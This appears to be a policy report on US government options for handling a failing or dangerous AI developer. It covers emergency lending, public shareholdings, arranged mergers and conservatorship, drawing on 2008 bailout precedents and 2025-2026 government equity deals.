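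The fund's main weakness is that it has little money. Congress gave it $1 billion in July 2025, available until September 30, 2027. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists up to $425 million for coal plants, $75 million for a coal export terminal, $50 million for power lines and $42 million for a gas pipeline. That leaves about $408 million at most, and the administration has also promised to help expand a Texas oil refinery. Congress can add money, as it did during the pandemic, when it provided $10 billion. The Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027, though for things such as minerals and missiles.

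A pending bill would extend the act to 2031 and raise the carryover cap to $2 billion. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, and in June Davidson (2026), a Republican representative from Ohio, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill. The pending bill would also abolish the waivers and let the fund's manager demand a claim on a borrower's collateral ahead of other lenders. An AI developer that had already pledged its best assets might then be unable to borrow.

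The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital can lend to companies that make technology important to defence. A law of July 2025 gave it $500 million to support up to $100 billion of loans, but for critical minerals and related industries, not AI. The $500 million can support that much lending only if expected losses average half a percent, which would be far too optimistic for a failing AI developer. The stopgap law also bars the Pentagon from using its temporary funding to start new programmes, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*.

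The Energy Department's loan office has more money but lends for energy projects. In November 2025 it lent $1 billion to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose electricity Microsoft had agreed to buy. The office could perhaps finance a power plant for a developer's data centre, but not wages or chip rental.

Agencies that already buy a developer's services could pay early. Federal law allows advance payments if they serve the public interest and the government gets adequate security, but an agency can't advance more than the contract is worth. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, also lets defence agencies change a contract in a supplier's favour, without getting anything in return, if that supplier is essential to national defence. This is probably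 the existing power best suited to the problem. But agencies can only use money Congress has already provided, and for large sums they must notify Congress and wait for 60 days of session to pass.

### A worked example: a 90-day bridge loan

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in cash and spends $4 billion more each month than it earns. Its cash will last about 75 days. If suppliers became nervous and demanded $3 billion in advance, the remaining $7 billion would last about 52 days.

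Officials want to keep the developer's services running for 90 days while they look for a buyer. Suppose $2.4 billion of the monthly $4 billion goes to training new models and $1.6 billion to everything else. Stopping training might not save the full $2.4 billion, because the developer may have promised to pay for chips whether it uses them or not.

| What the developer does | Monthly shortfall | Cost of 90 days | Loan needed if officials act at once | Loan needed once the cash is gone |
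|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps training | $4.0 billion | $12.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Stops training but still owes half its cost | $2.8 billion | $8.4 billion | None | $8.4 billion |
| Stops training and saves all its cost | $1.6 billion | $4.8 billion | None | $4.8 billion |

The developer could therefore get through the 90 days without public money if it stopped training while it still had cash. Its managers would probably prefer to keep training and hope for new investors, because without a new model the developer would fall behind its rivals and its shares could become worthless. Once the cash ran out, the cheapest way to bridge the 90 days would cost $4.8 billion.

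Officials would struggle to find even that much. If they could spend all of the Defense Production Act fund's remaining $408 million on the developer, it would cover about eight days of costs without training. The same money could back about $1.4 billion of loans with an expected loss of 30 percent, enough for less than a month. An advance payment of $200 million would cover four days. The Fed could easily create $4.8 billion or $12 billion, but could not lawfully lend it to this one company.

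The Exchange Stabilization Fund is probably the only source with enough usable money, so officials determined to act without Congress would most likely turn to it. The Chrysler case suggests that a court might not stop them in time, or ever decide whether they had broken the law. But Congress could punish Treasury afterwards, and suppliers might not trust a loan with such a weak legal basis.

Asking Congress would be safer if there were time. In 2008, with markets in panic, Congress took about two weeks to pass the law that created TARP. A developer with 75 days of cash could wait that long, but only if officials knew early how little it had left. The carmakers also had time to ask, but the Senate turned them down.

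## What control would a government shareholding bring?

When the government rescues a company, it can demand shares as well as repayment, so that taxpayers gain if the company recovers. Shares usually carry votes, but the government's control depends less on the size of its stake than on the rights that come with it and on how badly the company needs what the government is offering. In 2008 officials were running one company months before they received any of its shares, and in 2025 they kept a steel plant working by holding a single share that pays nothing.

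### AIG: a loan with most of the company attached

By September 16, 2008, AIG needed more than $75 billion to survive the week. The Fed offered to lend it $85 billion at 12 percent interest. In return, the government would get 79.9 percent of the company, and AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad, would have to step down. All but one of AIG's directors thought this was better than bankruptcy, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit's *Starr International Company v. United States* (2017). The board accepted the same day, without a vote by ordinary shareholders.

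Officials took charge of AIG at once. *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2015), the trial opinion from the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, describes teams from the New York Fed and its advisers arriving to oversee the business. Edward Liddy, whom the government had picked to replace Willumstad, started on September 18. That autumn, New York Fed staff told an AIG executive to stop negotiating with the banks on the other side of its derivatives contracts and took over the talks, but they won no discount from the banks.

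AIG did not issue the government's shares until March 2009, so officials had done all this as lenders. AIG obeyed because it could not survive without the loan. The loan and later aid also came with limits on executive pay, corporate expenses and lobbying. *US Treasury and FRB Announce Participation in AIG Restructuring Plan* (2009) lists these limits separately from the shares.

The New York Fed put the government's stake in AIG, nearly 80 percent, in a trust run by three independent trustees (ThinkAdvisor's *Fed Names Trustees For AIG* (2009) reported their appointments). The New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Frequently Asked Questions* explains that it wanted to avoid conflicts with its own work on bank supervision and monetary policy. The trustees did not sit on AIG's board, and the company's managers kept day-to-day control. Nor could the government vote on every shareholder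 proposal. In June 2009 AIG asked its ordinary shareholders to nearly double the number of shares it could issue. The government could not take part in that vote because it held preferred shares, and the proposal failed.

Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued the government over the stake. Its chairman, Maurice Greenberg, had run AIG until 2005. In 2015, a judge ruled that section 13(3) allowed the Fed to lend to AIG but not to take its shares. He called the stake an illegal exaction, meaning the government had taken property without legal authority. One of the New York Fed's outside lawyers had written on September 17, 2008, that the government was "on thin ice and they know it". The judge still awarded Starr nothing, because without the loan its shares would have been worthless.

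The appeals court threw out the ruling in 2017. It held that any claim over the 79.9 percent stake belonged to AIG itself, whose board had refused to sue. It did not decide whether the Fed had broken the law. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*. By then the government had sold its AIG shares and made a $22.7 billion profit.

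In another emergency, it would be risky for officials to take an AI developer's shares first and argue about the law later, because the obstacle that stopped Starr's lawsuit would not stop a developer whose own board decided to sue. The Fed also can't repeat the AIG deal, because the law now bars it from lending to rescue a single company.

### Bank shares with few votes

The preferred shares that Treasury bought in nine large banks in October 2008 gave it much less control. They carried votes on only a few matters, such as a merger that would harm Treasury's rights or issuing new shares that would rank above its own. Treasury could choose two directors if a bank missed six quarterly dividends. Even in 2009, when it acquired about a third of Citigroup's ordinary shares, Treasury said it would vote only on major matters such as electing directors.

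*The Shareholder's Brake*, Scenarica's newsletter article about public stakes in AI companies, argues that Treasury kept its bank stakes temporary and mostly non-voting because permanent ownership would compromise the government as a regulator. A more practical reason was that healthy banks would have resisted giving up control, and Treasury wanted them to take the money along with weak ones so that taking it would not mark a bank as failing.

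### Stakes taken in 2025 and 2026

The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* counts more than a dozen companies in which the second Trump administration has taken stakes. The administration took these stakes without a financial crisis, and their terms vary widely.

| Company | Where the money came from | Size of stake | Votes and vetoes | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Steel, June 2025 | None; the government used its power to block foreign takeovers | One "golden share" with no financial value | One director, and a presidential veto over plant closures, moving jobs abroad and other decisions | No end date |
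| MP Materials (rare earths), July 2025 | $400 million under the Defense Production Act | About 15 percent, counting shares it can acquire later | No board seat | Can convert its preferred shares and sell |
| Intel (chips), August 2025 | $8.9 billion in grants, mostly under the CHIPS Act of 2022 | 9.9 percent, and a right to buy 5 percent more if Intel gives up control of its chip factories | No board seat; votes with Intel's board on most matters | Can sell; no deadline |

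The government got the most power at US Steel, where it paid nothing, and hardly any formal power at Intel, where it paid the most. In September 2025, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that the president would use his veto.

The government could demand that veto because Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, needed permission to buy US Steel. At MP Materials, the government's influence comes mainly from being a customer, since the Pentagon guaranteed a minimum price for the company's rare earths and agreed to buy its magnets for ten years. The Energy Department used a loan in a similar way in October 2025, taking rights to 5 percent of Lithium Americas when it eased the loan's terms.

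A government can also have more influence than its formal rights suggest. Two weeks before the Intel deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. A company under that kind of pressure may do what officials ask, whatever its shareholder agreement says.

The deals have continued in 2026. In May the Commerce Department agreed to give nine companies working on quantum computing $2.013 billion in grants in exchange for shares. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries planned to give the government a stake of about 1 percent (Deutscher 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). A stake that small would rarely affect a shareholder vote.

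None of these routes would work well for an AI developer. CHIPS Act money is for semiconductors, and the government can use its power over foreign takeovers only if there is a foreign buyer. The Defense Production Act fits better, but its fund has at most $408 million left. That would buy less than 0.03 percent of Anthropic at its $1.5 trillion valuation, or about 4 percent of a developer whose value had collapsed to $10 billion.

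### How new shares dilute old ones

A company that sells new shares to the government keeps the money, but the sale dilutes its existing shareholders, meaning they own a smaller fraction of the company. Many technology companies have shares with extra votes, which let founders keep control after selling most of the company.

Suppose a developer has 1 billion shares worth $100 each. Its founders own 100 million special shares with 20 votes each, and other investors own 900 million ordinary shares with one vote each. The table shows what the government would get in four deals, ignoring any effect on the share price.

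| Deal | Government's share of the company | Government's share of the votes | Value of existing shares afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $25 billion for new ordinary shares at $100 | 20 percent | 8 percent | $100 billion |
| Pays $25 billion after the price has fallen to $10 | 71 percent | 46 percent | $10 billion |
| Receives one free new share for every existing share, special shares included | 50 percent | 50 percent | $50 billion |
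| Receives one golden share | Almost none | Almost none, but it has vetoes | About $100 billion |

In the second deal, the government owns nearly three quarters of the company but can't win a vote on its own. Officials could fix this by insisting that the founders give up their extra votes, and a company that desperate would probably agree.

Dilution can later shrink the government's own stake. If the company in the third deal issued another 200 million shares to employees, the government's stake would fall from 50 percent to about 45 percent. To stay at 50 percent, the government would need a right to receive another 200 million shares itself.

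### Proposals for public stakes in AI companies

On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that the public could become "a partner with the companies" by receiving pieces of them, and that he had spoken to all of them. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sam Altman first pitched the idea to Trump in early 2025, and that the recent talks were about companies giving up shares voluntarily. Vice President JD Vance has also said that Trump supports a public stake, according to *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* (Tom's Hardware).

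On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government about 5 percent of its shares, worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Altman wanted other leading developers to do the same and the shares to go into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money. According to Scenarica, Anthropic would not discuss giving up shares and proposed a tax on the AI industry to pay for a public dividend. Anthropic has since listed on the stock market, so its directors would now have to justify such a gift to outside shareholders, and 5 percent would be worth about $75 billion.

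On June 18 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would impose a one-time tax on companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI. The bill covers data centres, chips and advanced robotics as well as models. Each company would pay the tax by issuing enough new shares of every class for the government to own half, as in the third deal above, and would have to top up the government's stake whenever it issued more. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days.

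Under the bill, a seven-member commission, nominated by the president from lists supplied by Congress, would vote the shares and choose as many directors as the shares allowed. This would give officials a say in how a solvent developer behaves, but the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing one.

David Sacks, by then the White House's former AI adviser, opposed the bill. He joked that he could almost support it as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened the public, but warned that government-owned AI could watch and manipulate citizens. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks public ownership is a good start but that the proposals focus too much on revenue. AI companies seldom pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to raise money, which would shrink its stake. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*,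 he favors a golden share that lets officials regulate the companies instead.

None of these ideas had become law or produced a fund by late August, when Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, was still discussing whether there should be one. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, says a president can't create such a fund by executive order. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) noted at the time that Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by January 3, 2027.

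### Could officials use their shares to stop a training run?

Shareholders elect a company's directors but do not vote on training runs. The directors appoint the managers, who make most decisions. A 5 percent stake like the one OpenAI suggested would not normally be enough to elect a director, so it would give officials no power to block the company's decisions.

Sanders's bill comes closer. His office promises that the commission would use its votes to block harmful decisions, and that Americans would be able to "slow it down" (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). If the public's directors held exactly half the seats, they could block any proposal that needed the board's approval, because a tied vote fails. But they couldn't order managers to stop a run already under way, because that motion would tie too. Their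 power would depend on whether the company's rules required managers to get the board's approval before starting a large run, which the bill does not require.

Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a plan from the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, would give the public a board majority by having it appoint or elect 50 percent of directors plus one. In practice, half the seats might be enough for control. The American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, expects other directors to change their positions for fear of government retribution.

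Boards are also slow. Directors would have time to meet during a large training run, which can last for months, but a board would be far less useful if someone were already copying the model's weights.

### Rights that a safety-minded stake would need

Officials who wanted a stake for safety reasons would do better to list the decisions they need to control and write that control into the company's charter or a contract. Delaware, whose law governs OpenAI and Anthropic, has expressly allowed companies since 2024 to sign agreements that give a shareholder vetoes, however many shares it holds.

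The most important control would be a veto over releasing a model, and preferably also over starting a very large training run. The developer would have to send officials its test results and wait for an answer. A deadline would stop officials from blocking a release by never answering, but they would need enough expert staff to meet it.

That veto would be of little use if the developer controlled all the information. A director can usually see company records, but few directors could test a model for dangerous abilities. Officials would need the right to have technical staff examine unreleased models, read incident reports and speak to employees without managers present.

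The agreement should also set a minimum security budget. The developer cannot meet that commitment once it runs out of money, so it should pay several months' worth of the budget into a separate account while it still can.

The terms on custody of the weights need to be the strictest, because a court cannot undo the harm once someone has copied them. The agreement could forbid anyone to sell, move or copy the weights without approval from a custodian chosen by the government. The systems that store the weights could enforce this by blocking any export unless both the company and the custodian agreed.

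Sanders's bill provides votes and board seats but none of these rights. The US Steel share comes closest to providing them, because it lets the government forbid particular decisions. A developer that needed a rescue might accept all four rights, but a solvent one could refuse unless it wanted something else from the government or Congress passed a law requiring it to accept them.

### When the regulator is also an owner

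A government that owns part of a developer loses money if its regulation lowers the developer's value. If a safety delay cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent from its March level, a 5 percent public stake would lose about $4.3 billion. The newsletter Scenarica argues that the banks and carmakers of 2008 posed no such conflict, because their regulators and shareholders both wanted them to be healthy. AI regulators may have to reduce a developer's value on purpose, by delaying a profitable model. The newsletter also quotes Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who fears that officials would become less willing to enforce safety rules that reduced the value of the government's investment.

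This conflict partly exists already. As Avi-Yonah describes, the economist Dean Baker points out that a 21 percent corporate tax works much like a 21 percent share of profits. Politicians also like a rising stock market and worry about falling behind China, so a 5 percent stake would probably change their behaviour only a little.

A public fund that held a 50 percent stake in AI companies and paid every citizen each year could change the government's incentives a lot. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone more than $1,000 a year at first. Payments would follow the fund's value, so a pause in AI development that lowered share prices by 10 percent could cost each person about $100 a year, and voters would notice. But voters might also blame the government for a disaster at a company it partly owned, as Avi-Yonah warns, and that would give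 officials some reason to be careful.

A trust could keep the shares away from the officials who regulate the company. But AIG's trustees, Considine, Feldberg and Foshee (2009), told Congress that they had to vote in Treasury's best interests and aim to maximise the stock's value. Trustees holding an AI developer's shares would find it hard to justify an expensive delay under the same instructions, so a trust meant to promote safety would need different ones.

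Sanders's bill would change company directors' duties, requiring them to promote public safety, workers' welfare, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even at the expense of profits. Shareholders could not sue them for doing so. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that companies run against their financial interests would earn less, which would shrink the fund. That is a serious problem if the fund is mainly meant to support the public, but less serious if its main purpose is safety. The directors' goals could also conflict, since a delay that improved safety might threaten solvency.

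A golden share deals with the conflict more directly. Its holder earns nothing from the company's growth, so it loses nothing by vetoing a decision, but it can still use the veto for other purposes. At US Steel, Trump holds the veto while he is president, and the government used it to keep a plant working. With a similar share in an AI developer, a president could demand jobs in a swing state, or the political control over AI that Sacks fears. A short list of vetoes, held by an agency that had to publish its reasons, would be harder to abuse.

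## Could officials arrange a merger with a stronger company?

A stronger company with its own money, staff and machines could also take over a failing developer. In 2008 officials preferred this kind of takeover to running a firm themselves, and they first arranged one for Bear Stearns over a weekend.

### How Bear Stearns was sold

On the evening of Thursday, March 13, 2008, regulators learned that Bear Stearns expected to file for bankruptcy the next morning. Lenders and customers were pulling out their money faster than Bear could replace it. Early on Friday the Fed lent Bear $12.9 billion through JPMorgan Chase, secured by $13.8 billion of Bear's assets.

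The companies announced that the loan could last for 28 days, but investors took it as proof that Bear was failing, and the shares plunged within half an hour of the market's opening. The bank State Street refused to lend to Bear overnight even after Timothy Geithner, head of the New York Fed, called to say that the Fed was backing Bear, according to the New Bagehot Project's *United States*, a Yale case study. That evening Geithner and Henry Paulson told Bear's chief executive to find a solution before Monday.

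Several companies looked at Bear, but they had only two days to examine a huge and risky balance sheet. Geithner told senators in *Actions by the New York Fed in Response to Liquidity Pressures* (2008) that only JPMorgan would consider a binding offer that also covered Bear's short-term debts. On Sunday morning JPMorgan grew nervous too, because it did not want part of Bear's mortgage portfolio. The Fed could not buy shares, and its only other way to gain time was to keep lending to Bear without limit while customers fled.

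The Fed therefore agreed to finance the assets that JPMorgan did not want. Under the final terms, described in the Federal Reserve's *Bear Stearns, JPMorgan Chase, and Maiden Lane LLC*, a new company bought about $30 billion of assets with roughly $29 billion from the New York Fed and $1 billion from JPMorgan. JPMorgan's money would absorb the first losses, so if the assets had lost $3 billion, JPMorgan would have lost $1 billion and the Fed $2 billion.

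JPMorgan announced on Sunday night that it would buy Bear for about $2 a share, down from a peak of $168 a year earlier. It also guaranteed Bear's trading obligations immediately, long before the merger closed, so Bear's trading partners no longer had a reason to leave.

Bear's shareholders still had to approve the sale, and employees, who owned about a third of the stock, were furious about the price. Within days JPMorgan raised its offer to $10 a share. In return, Bear issued JPMorgan enough new shares to give it 39.5 percent of the votes. The New York Stock Exchange normally requires a shareholder vote before a company issues that many shares, but it makes an exception when delay would seriously endanger the company's finances.

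A New York court dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit that December, refusing to second-guess directors who had acted fast to avoid bankruptcy. Wolinsky, Boczko and Moritz (2008), in *Court Rejects Challenge to JPMorgan Rescue of Bear Stearns*, read the decision as strong protection for directors in a crisis, though Wolinsky had argued JPMorgan's side. The law professors Kahan and Rock think the share issue was probably invalid under Delaware law, and that Delaware's court avoided ruling on it by letting the New York case go ahead. Delaware law also governs OpenAI and Anthropic, so their directors could not be sure of the same protection.

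### Threats and competing bids

Bank of America agreed to buy Merrill Lynch on September 15, 2008, and tried to back out in December, when Merrill's projected quarterly loss rose from $9 billion to $12 billion in six days. The merger agreement let Bank of America withdraw if Merrill's condition got much worse. Paulson told Bank of America's chief executive, Kenneth Lewis, that the government could or would remove the bank's managers and board if the bank used that clause. Officials also promised more public money.

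Lewis admitted that the threat changed his mind, according to *Bank of America* (Cuomo, 2009), a letter from New York's attorney general to Congress and other overseers. The board denied in its minutes that the threat influenced the directors. Shareholders learned of the losses only after the deal had closed.

Wachovia, a large bank, had two bidders. Citigroup offered about $2.1 billion in shares, on condition that the FDIC cover any losses above $42 billion on a $312 billion pool of loans. Days later Wells Fargo offered to buy the whole company with no FDIC help. Citigroup sued, and the Fed negotiated a truce between the banks before approving Wells Fargo's purchase on October 12.

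Wells Fargo's competing bid for Wachovia spared the FDIC a large risk, but it still benefited from public support. Alvarez (2010), in *The Acquisition of Wachovia Corporation by Wells Fargo & Company*, explains that a tax notice issued on September 30 made the purchase more valuable to Wells Fargo. Congress later called the notice's legal basis doubtful and ended it for new deals.

### Who could buy an AI developer?

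The most natural buyer is a cloud provider that already runs the developer's models. Microsoft supplies computing power to OpenAI and owns part of it, and Amazon and Google have the same relationship with Anthropic. Such a buyer would not have to move the model to new machines, and it would lose a major customer if the developer failed.

A rival developer is less likely to have spare machines, so it would probably have to take over the failing company's data-centre contracts too.

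Those contracts could deter any buyer. Suppose a developer's business is worth $20 billion, but it has promised to pay $100 billion for computing that a buyer could now rent elsewhere for $70 billion. The contracts cost $30 billion more than they are worth, so a buyer that honoured them would lose $10 billion even if it paid nothing for the company.

A loan like the Fed's would not solve this, even if the law still allowed one for a single company. The Fed took over assets of uncertain value, but the AI buyer would need relief from debts. The suppliers could provide that relief. If the developer closed, they would rent out the same machines for $70 billion and lose $30 billion, so any discount between $10 billion and $30 billion would leave both the suppliers and the buyer better off. Each supplier would prefer the others to give the discount, so officials could help by bringing them all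 together.

If a buyer isn't offered a discount, it could wait for bankruptcy and try to buy the business without its old contracts. That would be cheaper for the buyer, but the developer might lose staff and customers in the meantime.

### Could the approvals come in time?

| Step | Bear Stearns in 2008 | An AI developer today |
|---|---|---|
| Merger review | Bank regulators gave key approvals on the Sunday night | Usually a 30-day wait, or 15 days for certain bankruptcy sales |
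| Foreign-investment review | Not needed, because JPMorgan is American | 45 days if the buyer is foreign, and up to 60 more in a difficult case |
| Shareholder vote | JPMorgan obtained 39.5 percent of the votes beforehand | Weeks for a listed company, possibly days for a private one |

The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* explains that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department can end the 30-day wait for merger review early. Either agency can also demand more documents, which often adds months. Until the wait is over, a buyer could lend the developer money or guarantee its bills, but it could not take control. JPMorgan, by contrast, began overseeing Bear's operations the night it signed the deal.

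Competition was hardly an issue when the Fed reviewed JPMorgan's purchase of Bear's small bank. Regulators measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. The purchase left this total unchanged at 1,118 in New York banking, according to the Federal Reserve's *Order Approving the Acquisition of Control of a Bank* (2008).

A merger of two AI developers would look very different. If five developers each had 20 percent of the market, the index would be 2,000, and a merger of two would raise it to 2,800. The government's 2023 merger guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. Even if the failing developer's share had shrunk to 5 percent, selling the company to a rival with 20 percent would add 200. The guidelines are still in use. In *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess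 AI deals*, Brown (2026) reports that an FTC lawyer said in January 2026 that they were helping the agency assess such deals.

The companies could then turn to the failing-firm defence, which permits a merger that harms competition if the seller would otherwise probably go out of business, has little hope of reorganising, and has no buyer that would harm competition less. The FTC applied this test strictly in 2026 to Fairfield Medical Center, an Ohio hospital, which ended up with a buyer that had no other hospital in the hospital's county. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned that "financial distress is not a blank check for mergers", according to Fierce Healthcare's *FTC claims Ohio hospital's acquisition pivot as antitrust victory*.

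Ferguson expects a seller to approach every plausible buyer and to give each one enough time and equal access to information. Bradley's *Before Exclusivity* (2026) points out that Ferguson's statement is not binding law. Still, a developer that sold itself to a rival in a weekend would struggle to meet the standard. A developer with 75 days of cash could meet it by starting early, but its managers might fear that news of the search would frighten customers.

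Federal agencies could decide not to challenge an emergency merger, but states could still challenge it. States have recently challenged several deals that federal agencies let through, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Antitrust M&A Snapshot* (2026).

A foreign buyer would face a separate national-security review. The president can block the purchase or undo it later, so the buyer would be unwise to pay before the review ended.

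Shareholder approval could be the slowest step at a listed company such as Anthropic, which would have to send shareholders detailed documents and call a vote. OpenAI is still private, so it could get written consent from its main shareholders much faster, though its nonprofit parent would also have a say.

### What pressure do officials have?

No official can order one company to buy another. The threat to remove Bank of America's directors worked because bank regulators had great power over the buyer and could offer it money. No comparable regulator can make that threat to Microsoft or Amazon.

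Officials would have more influence over a seller that needed public money, since they could make a short-term loan conditional on a sale. They could offer a buyer government contracts or an early end to merger review, and the president could criticise a company in public, as Trump did with Intel. A solvent developer could ignore most of this pressure, and it might also be too expensive to buy. Few companies could afford Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, even if they paid with their own shares.

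Officials might instead ask several rivals to share a failing developer's customers, but that would be legally risky for the rivals. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. An agreement to divide up customers would be a more conventional antitrust violation, and informal support from the White House would not make it legal.

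### The industry's own fast deals

AI companies have taken on other companies' staff and licensed their technology without buying the companies themselves. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders of the AI developer Inflection and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. That August, Google hired the founders of Character.AI, a chatbot company, and some of their colleagues, and licensed its technology for a reported $2.7 billion.

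The quickest transfer involved Windsurf, which made AI tools for programmers. After a planned sale to OpenAI collapsed in July 2025, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some researchers and paid about $2.4 billion, part of it for a licence. Another start-up, Cognition, agreed over the following weekend to buy the rest of the company.

Such deals show that staff can move within days if a buyer pays enough. They may still fall under merger law. Britain's competition authority decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, but cleared it.

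For a dangerous model, a staff-and-licence deal could be worse than a full purchase. The old company usually keeps its weights while the licensee gets a copy, so two companies have to guard them, and the old company may have lost the people who knew how to do so. Officials who help arrange such a deal should insist on moving the security team and deleting any unneeded copies.

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in a complete merger that valued xAI at $250 billion and joined an expensive AI developer to a stronger company. But Elon Musk controlled both, so the buyer and seller did not have to overcome the distrust that nearly stopped JPMorgan.

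### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a promise that might seem to prepare for a merger. If a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

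The clause was meant to prevent a race that left no time for safety, and it does not cover a developer running out of money. It does not require OpenAI to sell itself or hand over its weights, and it leaves the details to later agreements. OpenAI would also have to judge whether a competitor's values were good enough.

It is unclear whether the promise still holds. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026, but a newer statement of principles from April leaves the promise out. In that statement, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects only periods of collaboration with other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems. OpenAI now says these principles guide its work. Officials could remind OpenAI's directors of the charter during negotiations, but they should not plan a rescue around it.

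### Would a merger leave too few developers?

The main objection to an arranged merger is that it would leave fewer, more powerful developers. The buyer would gain customers, researchers and perhaps a better model, and could raise prices or put more pressure on politicians. It would also be harder to rescue if it failed later, because fewer companies would be strong enough to buy it.

If the developer would otherwise close, the merger would cause less of this harm, because the number of developers would fall by one either way. But a closure might spread its staff and customers among several rivals, whereas a merger would give most of them to one. The objection is most convincing when the developer could survive on its own or a buyer from outside the industry is available.

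A buyer may also inherit dangerous work. Bank of America learned how bad Merrill's losses were only after it agreed to the deal. The buyer of an AI developer could find that a model was more dangerous than the seller had admitted, or that someone had already stolen a copy. The buyer would also be tempted to continue the research because it had paid for it.

Supporters of a merger can reply that a competent owner protects model weights better than a liquidator, whose job is to raise money for creditors. A large technology company has a security team, can keep the engineers who know where the copies are, and has a commercial reason to keep the weights secret. This argument is good when the main danger is theft, but much weaker when the danger is the developer's own conduct, because a company can guard a model well and still release it recklessly.

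General merger law gives officials no clear way to weigh safety against competition. Banking law is more flexible, since the Fed may approve a bank merger that harms competition if the benefits to the community clearly outweigh the harm. Britain went further in 2008, when ministers made financial stability a ground for approving Lloyds' takeover of HBOS, a failing bank, despite competition concerns. Lloyds then needed a government rescue, partly because of HBOS's bad loans.

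Congress could create a similar exception for an AI developer whose weights would otherwise be at risk. The safest buyer would often be a cloud provider with strong security and no leading model of its own, even if a rival developer offered more money. If only a rival was willing to buy, officials could require, as a condition of approval, an inventory of every copy of the weights and an outside review of dangerous projects before the buyer resumed them.

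## Could the government take over an AI developer and run it

If no suitable company will buy a failing developer, or if a solvent developer's owners are the danger, officials might want to run the developer themselves. In September 2008 they took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and both opened as usual on the Monday morning. Officials could do this because Congress had just passed a law for the purpose, but no such law covers AI developers.

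### How officials took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's old regulator already had the power to put them into conservatorship. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the regulator could not realistically do so because it had no money to run them. On July 13, 2008, Henry Paulson asked Congress for a stronger regulator and for permission to put an unspecified amount of public money into both companies. He told senators that if people knew he had a "bazooka", he might never have to take it out. Congress passed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act on July 30. The companies still had enough influence to get a clause requiring their consent to any government investment.

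The act created the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) and gave its director 12 grounds for a takeover, any one of which was enough. The U.S. Code's *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities* lists them. They include cases where the company owes more than it owns, is likely to miss payments, hides records from examiners, or operates in an unsafe condition, and cases where its board or shareholders consent.

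Officials still had to show that the companies were in trouble. In August, examiners from the Fed estimated that the two might together lose $60 billion to $70 billion, which suggested that both were already insolvent. But FHFA's examiners had just written to the companies saying their capital was adequate. Jester, Kabaker and colleagues (2018) recall in *Rescuing the Mortgage Giants* that FHFA staff suggested citing unsafe practices instead. Treasury officials and the Fed thought those offences far too minor to justify a takeover. The outside examiners modelled what would happen if house prices kept falling, which eventually persuaded FHFA to change its assessment.

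FHFA sent both companies damning reviews on September 4, and Paulson, Ben Bernanke and FHFA's director, James Lockhart, then met their boards. Paulson said he would put in money only if the companies were in conservatorship. Lockhart later said officials had made their case so strong that the directors "did not have a choice". The act also protected directors from lawsuits by shareholders and creditors if they consented in good faith. Both boards consented on September 6.

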